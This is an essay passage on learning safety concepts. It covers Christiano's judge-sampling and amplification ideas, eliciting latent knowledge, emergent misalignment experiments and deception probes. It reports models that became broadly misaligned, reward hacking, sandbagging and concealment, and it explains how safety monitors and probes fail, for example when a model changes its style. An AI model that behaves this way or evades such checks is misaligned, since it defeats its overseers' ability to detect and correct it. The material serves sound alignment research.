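Christiano doubted that low impact had a clean definition, and the Arbital page describes several problems that support his doubt. One is the AI that cures cancer and then causes other deaths to compensate. Another, which Stuart Armstrong noticed, involves two AIs that share a task. If either did nothing, the other would do the whole job, so each concludes that its own actions make almost no difference. Together they can have an enormous impact while each incurs almost no penalty. A third problem is that any action eventually rearranges the air, so a measure that counts displaced atoms gives the AI little reason not to steer a hurricane.

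*Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* raises the possibility that an impact measure will miss impactful actions unless the AI can predict at a near-human level. If so, programmers who write the rules by hand still have to trust a learned model of the world, because even a perfect definition of impact has to be applied to the consequences that model predicts.

A written definition may also fail when the AI becomes more capable. Arbital points out that the penalty on the number of things affected could work as intended while the AI models its actions as affecting only a few things, then stop working once the AI learns that every action affects everything. This could surprise even programmers who understood the formula perfectly. But Yudkowsky foresaw the failure by thinking about the formula, before anyone had built the AI, and nobody could do that for a learned measure they knew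 only through its test scores.

In another Arbital thread, Christiano also observed that hand-coding had done so badly against learning that even reasoning with probabilities looked like something AI systems should learn for themselves. He expected that turning safety problems into learning problems would make vague philosophical questions precise, by restating them as questions about how to get a higher reward in a specified environment. He also expected it to let researchers concentrate on what learning can't solve and leave the rest to people with better learning systems.

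The record since then favours learning even more. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith, who had joined the AI company Anthropic but spoke only for himself, said it had not been very hard to get AIs that are reasonable assistants. He complained that some people count every alignment failure as evidence but ignore the successes. The complaint is fair, though the successes come from systems that have had little opportunity to do catastrophic harm.

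Yudkowsky replied directly to the appeal to experiment, arguing that experiments might not test the part that matters in time. If small systems appeared to learn the concept perfectly, he would say that the test problems were just like the training problems. He expected Christiano to answer that a superhuman system would generalise across bigger differences because it was smarter, and he would then object, "But you're not testing the mission-critical part of the assumption." If the small systems did badly, Christiano could say that more predictive power would fix them, and Yudkowsky would doubt that the world would last until it did. So the dispute might be empirical, as Christiano said, but people might still be unable to settle it before they had to act.

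### A judge with fifty times the resources

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky about more than the low-impact thread suggests. In a March 2016 discussion of an AI that makes burritos, Christiano (2016) distinguished two ways to rely on a learned concept. One is to hope that the AI will extend the concept to new cases as people intended, which he felt "hopeless" about. The other is to define the concept by the verdict of a judging process that people can run, and hope only that the AI doesn't make mistakes about the verdict.

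For the car painter, people might define a harmful change as one that a panel with plenty of time and computing power would call harmful. If the AI comes up with replicating paint, they can ask the panel and train on its answer, rather than guess how the old labels apply to that paint.

It would be expensive to ask the panel about everything, so Christiano proposed to ask about a random sample. If producing a plan costs 1 unit, judging it costs k units, and people judge a fraction p of all plans, then

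average cost per plan = 1 + p·k.

With p = 0.01 and k = 50, a judge with fifty times the producer's resources increases total resource use by only half, to 1.5 times what the producer uses alone.

This also answers one of the objections to testing. The earlier bounds from clean tests failed because the test plans came from a different source than the plans in use. Here the judged plans are a random sample of the planner's current proposals, so a bound on the error rate applies to those proposals. The bound goes out of date when the planner changes, but people can keep drawing new samples.

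The weakness is that a single harmful plan has a 99 per cent chance of not being in the sample. That is acceptable in training, where the planner can learn from the harmful plans that are caught, but it gives almost no protection against a disaster that only has to happen once. Judging every plan before the AI acts on it would raise the cost from 1.5 to 51. To avoid that, people would have to either trust the planner's training or screen the other 99 per cent with a cheap classifier that predicts the judge's verdict, and that classifier would itself be a learned safety concept.

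Much also depends on how strong the judge has to be. Christiano thought it probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the producer. Even with that advantage, he didn't think people could simply ask the judge for a rating, and he said the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that would let the judge win. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that the AI could neither take over nor fool with poisons unknown to its builders. He thought it would be much simpler to generalise conservatively from good examples than to define an ideal criterion.

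People would also need a judge stronger than the best AI. Christiano's broader plan was to build one up in rounds. In each round, people would work with AI assistants from the previous round to judge and train the next AI, which would then assist them. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky objected that he could see no concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked, because Christiano's answers to some of his questions seemed to make other difficulties worse. One such difficulty was that ordinary training would give the first AI squiggles, and that AI would then help train its successors.

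### Training on the strange cases

In his 2018 reply to Yudkowsky's worry about squiggles, Christiano agreed that people should expect trouble if they train a model on normal inputs and then let powerful optimisation find weird ones. He proposed training on the weird inputs too. Developers would keep collecting and judging the planner's proposals as they change, and would update the model each time.

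He thought the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks getting, in practice, the kind of guarantee that mathematicians prove in the theory of online learning. A textbook case shows what such a guarantee looks like. A learner starts with N candidate rules, one of which is right. For each new case it goes with the majority of the rules still in play, finds out the true answer, and discards every rule that got it wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so

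number of mistakes ≤ log₂ N.

Suppose a learner starts with a million candidate rules, one of which is exactly right. If it predicts by majority vote and discards every rule that proves wrong, it makes at most 19 mistakes. This bound holds for any sequence of cases, including one that an opponent has chosen to cause trouble, so distribution shift doesn't break it. Although neural networks don't vote among a list of rules, and real training doesn't guarantee that any candidate is exactly right, the bound is a stronger kind of assurance than a test score.

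It requires somebody to supply the true answer every time and everyone to survive the 19 mistakes. If one of those mistakes is approving replicating paint, the correction comes too late. Christiano called this the harder problem. His example was a model that responds to a change in its inputs by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it.

He hoped that wide safety margins would make such failures avoidable. A model doesn't have to reproduce the intended boundary of "harmful" exactly if it stays far from anything irreversible. The car painter could refuse many good paints and still finish the job. Another commenter doubted that this would work for large tasks. If an AI is helping to prevent a nuclear war, the commenter argued, avoiding catastrophe can't be separated from the rest of the job and given its own margin. Splitting the work into many small decisions doesn't help much either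 if a single error in the AI's model of the world makes them all go wrong.

The margin therefore looks more promising for limited tasks with many acceptable solutions, such as painting cars, than for the tasks that would make people want a very powerful AI.

### Whether supervision can keep up

All of this would have to keep working as AI systems improved. In the same 2018 exchange, Christiano compared the problem to cryptography. He took Yudkowsky to be saying, in effect, that keeping secrets from eavesdroppers with more computing power would always take a lot of extra work. Christiano wanted to write something like a software library that works at any level of security. The first versions would take a lot of effort and go wrong a few times, but after that people could keep up with faster computers by running the same algorithms with higher security settings.

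Christiano put the chance that alignment scales well in this sense at more than 1 in 3, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90 per cent confident that it doesn't. These positions are closer than they sound, because Christiano's figure allows a probability of up to two thirds that people will need to do a lot of continuing work. He said he wanted institutions able to provide that work. He also said that this disagreement was not the main reason he and Yudkowsky differed about the overall situation.

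The comparison with cryptography is awkward for Christiano. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, but adds only slightly to the work of the people using it. Cryptographers know why the defender's advantage grows and which kinds of attack the argument covers. Nobody has found a comparable reason why a judge must stay ahead of a planner as both get more computing power. If someone did, people could trust the system at new levels of capability because they understood something about it, which is close to what Yudkowsky was asking for. But they would understand the training and judging process, and might still know little about the features inside the model.

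Christiano made a related point in December 2022, in a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour that Alfour's company, Conjecture, published. Alfour imagined a supervisor AI that can help people evaluate plans up to a day ahead, and a planner AI that learns to avoid plans that go wrong within a day. The planner then becomes able to plan years ahead and proposes a plan with disastrous long-term effects, which the supervisor approves. Christiano asked how the planner had learned to plan years ahead without having carried out any plans that long, and why the supervisor, with the same training data, could not have learned to evaluate such plans in the same way.

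This is a good question to ask of many stories in which an AI outgrows its safety checks. It applies most strongly to the setup Christiano described, where the planner and supervisor are two outputs of a single model. They share internal processing and see the same results from every experiment and tool. Training rewards the planner for plans that people like after hearing the supervisor's answers, and the supervisor for answers that people judge to be accurate. A frozen classifier next to an improving planner has no such protection, and Alfour's story describes that case very well.

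Alfour suggested that the planner would pick up new techniques from the real world. It might, for example, search the internet, try ten teaching methods and find that the tenth works. Christiano replied that the supervisor sees the same ten results. Alfour then raised a different worry, that the planner would become entangled with notes, tools and successor systems until most of the thinking happened outside the model that people had trained. Christiano thought this partly deferred the problem, since it makes aligning one AI hard by assuming that aligning the next one is hard. But he broadly agreed that adversarial training, looking inside the model and training on human ratings would not help with this risk.

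Sharing data doesn't guarantee that the supervisor will use the planner's knowledge. Christiano pointed out that training could always select a supervisor that reports the planner's implicit beliefs, and would select a different one only if it had a lower loss. A supervisor whose answers merely convince people might have a lower loss. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the model to report its knowledge instead, and Christiano said his own work focused on it.

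He was also more optimistic than Yudkowsky about what early experiments could reveal. He thought researchers would almost certainly be able to study, in the laboratory, AIs that cheat to get high rewards. If AIs ever began to behave well only to pursue other aims later, he put the chance that researchers could study that too at over 50 per cent. But he said experiments could mislead everyone if training on human evaluators' ratings reduced the risk of a takeover up to about human level and failed only above it. The tests would then look good until the AI passed the level at which people could check it, as Yudkowsky had feared.

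### Reliability without understanding

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, is similarly confident in learning, but for more general reasons. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he argues that interpretability, the study of the algorithms and representations inside an AI, is neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment. People already use specifications, regulations and contracts to control corporations and large software systems that they don't fully understand.

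Barak suspects that the concepts inside AI systems are inherently messy, and that no description of them will be both simple enough for a person to follow and accurate in 99.999 per cent of cases. He thinks safety needs accuracy more than simplicity. He still sees uses for interpretability, such as checking which of two training methods leads to more deception. He wants an AI to follow detailed specifications and, where these give no answer, to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. He adds that language models are already pretty good at simulating people. In effect, this is Christiano's predictor of human judgments, with specifications that take priority over it.

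The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks, because corporations consist of people, whose motives and limits other people know well. Software engineers, too, can usually read the part of a program that went wrong. Barak also uses aviation to show how long reliability takes to achieve. About one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold, and he doesn't think AI developers have 50 years.

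Barak's argument succeeds against the view that programmers must know which features a model uses, but they must still bound the model's errors. By the earlier arithmetic, establishing 99.999 per cent reliability takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the result holds only for cases like those tested. Barak himself says that nobody yet knows how to ensure compliance to such a standard, or how to make it hold up against adversaries. He deliberately presents his six points in their strongest form, and allows that interpretability may turn out to be necessary.

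### Concepts learned from human text

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about low impact, it was natural to imagine a learner with little information about human concerns beyond its labels. Developers now usually start from a model trained on human writing, which makes Christiano's view more likely to be right. That writing probably includes stories about self-replicating machines and the reasons people fear them, so a classifier built on the model might well flag replicating paint even if every labelled plan used brushes and spray guns.

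Carlsmith made a similar point in his 2025 talk to criticise a favourite analogy of Yudkowsky and Soares. Natural selection favoured creatures that passed on their genes, yet it produced people who want other things and use contraception. But our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to turn into a motive, whereas AIs that learn from human text do seem to have concepts of goodness, badness and many kinds of human character before developers start to shape their behaviour. Carlsmith also mentioned that researchers find features inside AIs that people can recognise, though he warned that the features that get attention are heavily selected.

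Human-like concepts can lead a model to generalise in ways that make sense in human terms but that its developers did not want. When developers train a model on bad code, for example, it may start to behave badly in matters unrelated to code, as though it had drawn a conclusion about what sort of character would write such code. Carlsmith also showed passages in which an AI, reasoning about whether to cheat, kept repeating phrases about "illusions" and "watchers" that hardly read like human thought. He thought it plausible that AIs will turn out quite alien in some respects.

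During questions, an audience member pointed out that two people can agree about all the ordinary cases and still disagree sharply about the best option that either could find by searching very hard. Carlsmith accepted that intense search is a reason to be scared about generalisation. He noted that ChatGPT draws a cat when asked for the most cat-like picture possible. That is weak evidence, since answering a request doesn't involve searching all possible pictures for the one that scores highest. He also suggested that small differences in a concept may matter less for an AI that refuses certain kinds of action. He imagined a man whose idea of honesty, "shmonesty", is slightly different from everyone else's, so he refuses to tell a slightly different set of lies, and it isn't obvious that he would be dangerous.

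Carlsmith was more comfortable with new situations than with new minds. If engineers copied a person's brain into a computer, they could get to know him well before trusting him with something important, but they would be foolish to give him an untested intelligence-enhancing drug on the same day. Human text gives a model a better starting point for unfamiliar plans than labels alone, and it probably covers replicating paint. It helps less with plans that no person has thought of, which a planner much more capable than people would be especially likely to propose.

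## Finding what the labels leave open

Anyone judging whether the car painter's classifier is fit to deploy can start with its labels. They list several rules that fit every label, look for cases where the rules disagree, and have people label those cases. They then discard the rules that got those cases wrong and repeat the process with the remaining rules.

Suppose people have so far labelled only the first two predicted changes in the table below. Three rules fit both labels. The important changes could be the large ones, the irreversible ones, or the ones a person would object to if told. Somebody then makes up the last three cases to tell the rules apart.

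| Predicted change | Large? | Irreversible? | Would a person object if told? | People's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners gasp at their pink cars | no | no | no | unimportant |
| A nuclear plant shuts down and releases radioactivity | yes | yes | yes | important |
| Fans in the paint shops stir thousands of tonnes of air, which soon settles | yes | no | no | unimportant |
| The painters burn a worn-out brush | no | yes | no | unimportant |
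| The painters take a car without asking and return it the next day | no | no | yes | important |

The fans rule out the size rule, and the brush rules out the irreversibility rule. The borrowed car rules out both, but nobody could have known that in advance. If people had called it unimportant, it would have ruled out only the third rule. Any two of the new cases are enough to settle which of the three rules is right. If the developers also run the existing classifier on the new cases before retraining it, they learn whether it behaves like any of the three.

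But other rules also fit all five labels, such as "it resembles a harm that has happened before". Radioactive leaks and car thefts have happened before, while nobody has ever been harmed by a burnt brush. This rule would allow replicating paint, and nothing in the table would lead anyone to think of it.

### Learners that ask for help

A learning system can help find the cases its labels leave open. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss "inductive ambiguity identification", the problem of getting a system to notice when its training data don't settle a case, and to ask a person only then. They illustrate it with an old story about an army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the American ones from a cloudy day, and the network had learned to judge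 brightness. They call the story a parable but add that something similar happened in the laboratory of the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, where a classifier learned to tell types of bug apart on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which varied with the day the slides were made.

One proposed solution is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning. The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and answers when all of these rules agree about a new case. Otherwise it returns "ambiguous", and a person supplies the label. A KWIK learner that had both brightness and tank type among its rules would return "ambiguous" for a bright picture of an American tank.

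In the simplest version there are N candidate rules and one of them is exactly right. Each question removes at least one wrong rule, and the right rule always survives, so

number of questions ≤ N − 1, and number of mistakes = 0.

The majority-vote learner described earlier makes up to 19 mistakes with a million candidate rules. The KWIK learner makes none, but in the worst case it asks 999,999 questions. Active learning, in which the system chooses the cases that people label, can require far fewer questions. If the system can always find a case that splits the remaining rules evenly, 20 labels are enough to pick out one rule in a million.

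A safety-relevant concept needs a guarantee of zero mistakes, but this guarantee holds only if the right rule is among the candidates. Suppose the only rules left are "resembles a past harm" and "uses a lot of material at the outset". Both classify replicating paint as safe, so the learner approves it without asking anyone. Taylor and colleagues also point out that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite lists. One variant works in some cases where the right rule is missing, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even if all the rules are linear.

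Neural networks don't come with a list of candidate rules, so later researchers trained networks to produce one. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn gave a single network several outputs. They trained the outputs to fit the labelled data but to differ from each other on unlabelled inputs from the setting where the network would be used. They then used a few extra labels to choose among the outputs. On image and language tasks where the labelled data left the intended rule open, the method could find a rule based on the intended features. However, it needs unlabelled inputs of the new kind, and nobody can supply plans for replicating paint before a person or an AI has thought of them.

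The procedure can only separate rules that are on the list, whether a person or an algorithm draws it up. It is still worth doing, because networks often learn rules that people can think of, as with brightness. But ruling out every other rule on the list does not show that the remaining one is right.

### Two rules that agree wherever people are right

The third rule in the table covers two different rules, because "if told" could mean told the facts or told what the monitoring report says. Suppose solvent seeps into the groundwater under a paint shop, but the report shows clean water. A person who knew the facts would object, but the labellers have read only the report, so they label the change unimportant. The two rules give the same label when the report is accurate, but when it is wrong and nobody notices, the labellers' answer matches the rule based on the report, which is the wrong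 one.

This is a problem for Christiano's own proposal of an agent that avoids whatever it predicts people would call problematic. He and two colleagues took it up in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake also gives good footage. To predict that footage correctly, the AI's predictor must account for the swap somewhere in its calculations. So the developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

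Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the footage. The two give the same answer in every situation that people judge correctly, so they have the same loss. But if the AI finds a swap that no person could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

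Errors in the labels make the problem worse. If people label 10,000 situations and get 20 wrong, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, but the direct translator will match only 9,980, so training would favour the human simulator.

Better labels can rule out some bad reporters, but not all of them. A trusted person could operate the vault by hand, try to fool colleagues who watch the footage, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while a watcher thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the watcher now gets the label wrong, as the developers wanted. But a reporter that imitates someone who has checked all 100 flaws gets it right, and it would still miss a flaw that no person could think of. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample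 to each of several schemes for better data, and concluded that training would also need some built-in preference for the direct translator.

They deliberately set a strict standard, rejecting a scheme as soon as they could describe one plausible way for it to fail, which doesn't show that it usually would. They found it plausible at first sight that a network would learn to translate directly, since the predictor has already inferred what happened, but they had no argument that it would. The two reporters would get the same score on any set of cases that people can label correctly, which is one reason researchers try to examine a model's internals.

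### Coins, insecure code and old bird names

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard early example of two rules that coincide in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it tended to ignore the coin and run to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system's abilities carry over to a new setting but it pursues a different goal from the intended one. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward on every training level. Developers can separate these two rules by moving the coin around during training, just as the borrowed car separates rules about importance, but only if they have thought of both.

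In more recent experiments, language models have learned rules that the experimenters had not thought of. Jan Betley and colleagues at the non-profit Truthful AI fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset, in this case 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. Nothing in the dataset marked the code as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised the Nazis and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. It recommended muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. Science Media Centre Spain's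 *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) gives a rate of 0 per cent for the original GPT-4o. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

The 6,000 examples fit the rule "write code with security flaws", but they also fit "do harm to the person asking" and "behave like a villain". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original study as finding that neither secure code nor insecure code with an educational purpose produced the effect. The educational control helps to separate the rules, because giving a student a flawed program for a security lesson is ordinary helpfulness, so such examples no longer favour the villain rule.

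Betley called it "a totally accidental finding", made while the team was studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. When the fine-tuned model rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100, the researchers grew curious and asked it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to give. It gave alarming answers only when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. A team that had only checked whether the model still refused dangerous requests could easily have judged it safe.

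In a later paper, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model began to behave as if it were the nineteenth century on topics unrelated to birds, for instance by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The training examples fit both "use old names for birds" and "answer as people did in the nineteenth century", and the model learned something like the second. Bruce Schneier's post *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces the paper's abstract.

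In another of their experiments, the training data consisted of 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none identified him on its own, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. In a third, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the setting of the first film, the model switched to the murderous Terminator's goals, although its training data included neither that year nor those goals. A reviewer looking for harmful examples would have found none in either dataset.

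These effects vary a lot from model to model. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less emergent misalignment than GPT-4o, and that the smaller GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that the original bird-name study found a broad nineteenth-century persona in GPT-4.1, a much weaker effect in an open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. So a team that knows how a dataset affected one model can't assume it will affect another the same way.

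### What later work explains

OpenAI researchers suggested that a model learns many personas from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning on insecure code or bad medical advice strengthens an immoral one. This would also explain the result with bird names, since most people who used the old names lived in the nineteenth century.

Several later results complicate the persona account. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic tastes gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones, or 5.88 per cent. A dataset of scatological preferences gave 4.52 per cent. Both rates are comparable to the 4.01 per cent that another group found after training on deliberately misaligned code, so training data can produce misaligned answers without containing anything malicious. The persona account could still explain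 these results if a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos also suggests a certain kind of character, but it doesn't predict much if almost any odd dataset suggests a bad one.

The form of the data matters as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote harmful advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the substance the same, which reduced the training's effect on misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, first found that 40 examples of good financial advice undid the misalignment caused by bad financial advice. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Nobody had listed length as a rival explanation, and it nearly led the researchers to conclude that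 misalignment is easy to cure.

A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from new examples. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measured how narrowly a newly trained behaviour stays within its training context. For reward hacking, which means gaming a score instead of doing the task, the measure fell from 51.0 to 5.8 when the model had already had a round of training on the same behaviour. This suggests that the labels alone are not enough to predict how a concept will generalise.

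*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute why narrow data generalises so broadly. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment for the same answers changes substantially with the judge or the judge's threshold. The broad generalisation seems real, because many groups have reproduced it, but small differences between measured rates probably mean little.

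### Whether anyone can predict it

The people who discovered emergent misalignment did not predict it, but Li and colleagues argue that it was predictable. Before any fine-tuning, they ran the training examples and 822 unrelated prompts through the original model and measured how far each prompt's internal representation lay from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, the model gave worse answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and a score for evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

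This is an advance, but it mainly predicts where misalignment will appear in a model that has become misaligned. Li and colleagues chose datasets already known for causing misalignment, and they reported results for the network layer with the best correlation. A developer with a folder of insecure code in 2024 would have had no particular reason to score the model's answers for evil.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tried to predict how much a behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models on, for example, unsafe medical advice, and compared the rate of unsafe answers on medical questions with the rate on another topic, such as do-it-yourself repairs. Across many training settings, the two rates followed the relation

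Φ⁻¹(rate on the other topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into the matching position on a bell curve, and α and β are constants for that pair of topics. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical answers half the time would give unsafe repair advice 16 per cent of the time. At 84 per cent on medicine, it would reach 34 per cent on repairs. Common ways of restraining the training mostly moved models along the line, so they reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned about medicine. Training only the last few layers made the line flatter.

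Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The predictions were very accurate for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, with a median R² of 0.94 (1 would be perfect), but the median for unsafe answers was only 0.67. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a slope of 0.16 for one pair of topics, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. The predictions therefore work worst for the behaviour that matters most for safety, and they require someone to have already measured the other topic in similar models.

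*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a search for datasets that change a small model's behaviour in ways a reader wouldn't expect. Of the datasets found, 72 per cent had the same side effect in all five other models tested. Auditors also tried to pick each dataset's side effect from a list of options. The side effect carried over to all five models for 84 per cent of the datasets that at least one auditor got right, and for 53 per cent of those that every auditor got wrong. The most surprising effects were less general, but this is only mildly reassuring because more than half of them still carried over. The researchers searched for such datasets, so these figures don't show how often ordinary training data have surprising effects.

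*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether forecasters can predict how training will change a model's behaviour. It uses more than 5,000 questions of the form "Will training this model on this dataset significantly increase this kind of misbehaviour?", covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. It scores forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster ranks a random case where the misbehaviour increased above a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Leading language models that read a sample of the data and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

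A more elaborate system reached 0.80 on unseen models and datasets. In this system, one AI searches the dataset for corrupting patterns, another rates how coherently the data push towards each kind of misbehaviour, and a simple statistical model combines the ratings with past frequencies. The system relies almost entirely on the strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour, whichever kind the question is about. This fits the finding that narrow flaws have broad effects.

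On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the system was right 69.7 per cent of the time. In the original test set, misbehaviour increased in only about 22 per cent of cases. If the system is equally accurate for both outcomes, then out of 1,000 such cases it will catch 153 of the 220 real increases, miss 67, and raise 236 false alarms. This accuracy is good enough to decide which datasets people should examine first, but much too weak to clear a dataset for a system that could do serious harm. Chen and colleagues also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and when they used the forecasts to clean a real dataset, the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear. The forecasters only had to consider 16 kinds of misbehaviour that earlier research had identified, and did not have to find new ones.

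## Testing the concept on unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will learn from its training data, so developers have to test the trained concept on inputs unlike that data. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for deception. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that they train on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A probe learns "deceptive" from labelled examples, just as the car painter's classifier learned "important change".

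### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. To train a linear probe, researchers pick a layer, collect these lists for passages labelled honest or deceptive, and fit one weight to each number. If x is the list for one token, its score is

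s(x) = w · x + b,

where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The most common fitting method, logistic regression, turns s into a value between 0 and 1 and adjusts w and b to reduce the same loss that trains the side-effects classifier. The language model itself doesn't change. Researchers often average the token scores to get one score for the whole passage.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive passages scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a deceptive passage with an honest one, and the deceptive passage scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest passages higher than deceptive ones.

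AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks deceptive passages above honest ones, but a monitor in use needs a threshold for flagging passages. Some studies therefore also report how many deceptive passages a probe catches at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones.

### Near-perfect scores and where they stop

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each training example combined a simple factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. Because the statement was the same in both cases and broke off early ("The blue whale is the..."), the probe could only separate them by the instruction's effect on the model's activations.

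These probes then did well on much more complex cases, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. This is impressive transfer from a few trivial facts, and the kind of result Christiano would have hoped for. But the probes sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and follow-up work found that they often flagged fiction and role-play.

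Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model from Google, and the average AUROC over ten deception datasets was only 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the prompt told the model to lie, but 0.374 on a dataset in which prompts pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions, such as "pretend you are a deceptive person", explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 per cent.

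Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used Apollo's design on Llama-3.1-8B with 306 true facts, a fifth of which they held back for testing. Their best probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the held-back facts. On two outside datasets combined, its AUROC was 0.722, but it scored much higher on AI Liar (0.974) than on Roleplaying (0.706).

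The two datasets differ in what distinguishes a lie from an honest answer. In AI Liar, a sales assistant assures a customer that a T-shirt contains no cotton, and only the assistant's instructions determine whether this is true. The probe's training data also paired identical words with different instructions. In Roleplaying, the instructions stay the same and the answers differ. For example, a student with a late assignment either admits to procrastinating or falsely claims that his grandmother had an operation. The combined score is close to the Roleplaying score because Roleplaying has 742 examples and AI Liar only 54. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probe caught 7.8 per cent of the Roleplaying lies, or about 29 of 371.

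Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying, with a model almost nine times the size of the one Bajwa and Poesio tested. They think scale is a plausible reason for the difference in scores, but they tested only that one model. If they are right, better models may give better probes without extra effort.

### Shortcuts that ordinary tests miss

In *Rift* (2026), Petr Nyoma trained a probe on a small model's lies about geography. The probe then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. This may not show broad transfer, because all the lies followed the same template and the probe may have learned that template. Nyoma acknowledges that a stricter test would change the format of the deception as well as the topic.

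In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested whether deception probes still work when a model changes its style. He trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and all of them scored at least 0.998 on held-back data. He then had the models give honest and false answers in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and Shakespeare. The largest model's probe fell to an average of 0.485, no better than guessing. Kumar suspects that the probes relied on stylistic signs that a model had been told to lie, such as hedging and shorter answers, and that telling it to talk like a pirate overwrites those signs.

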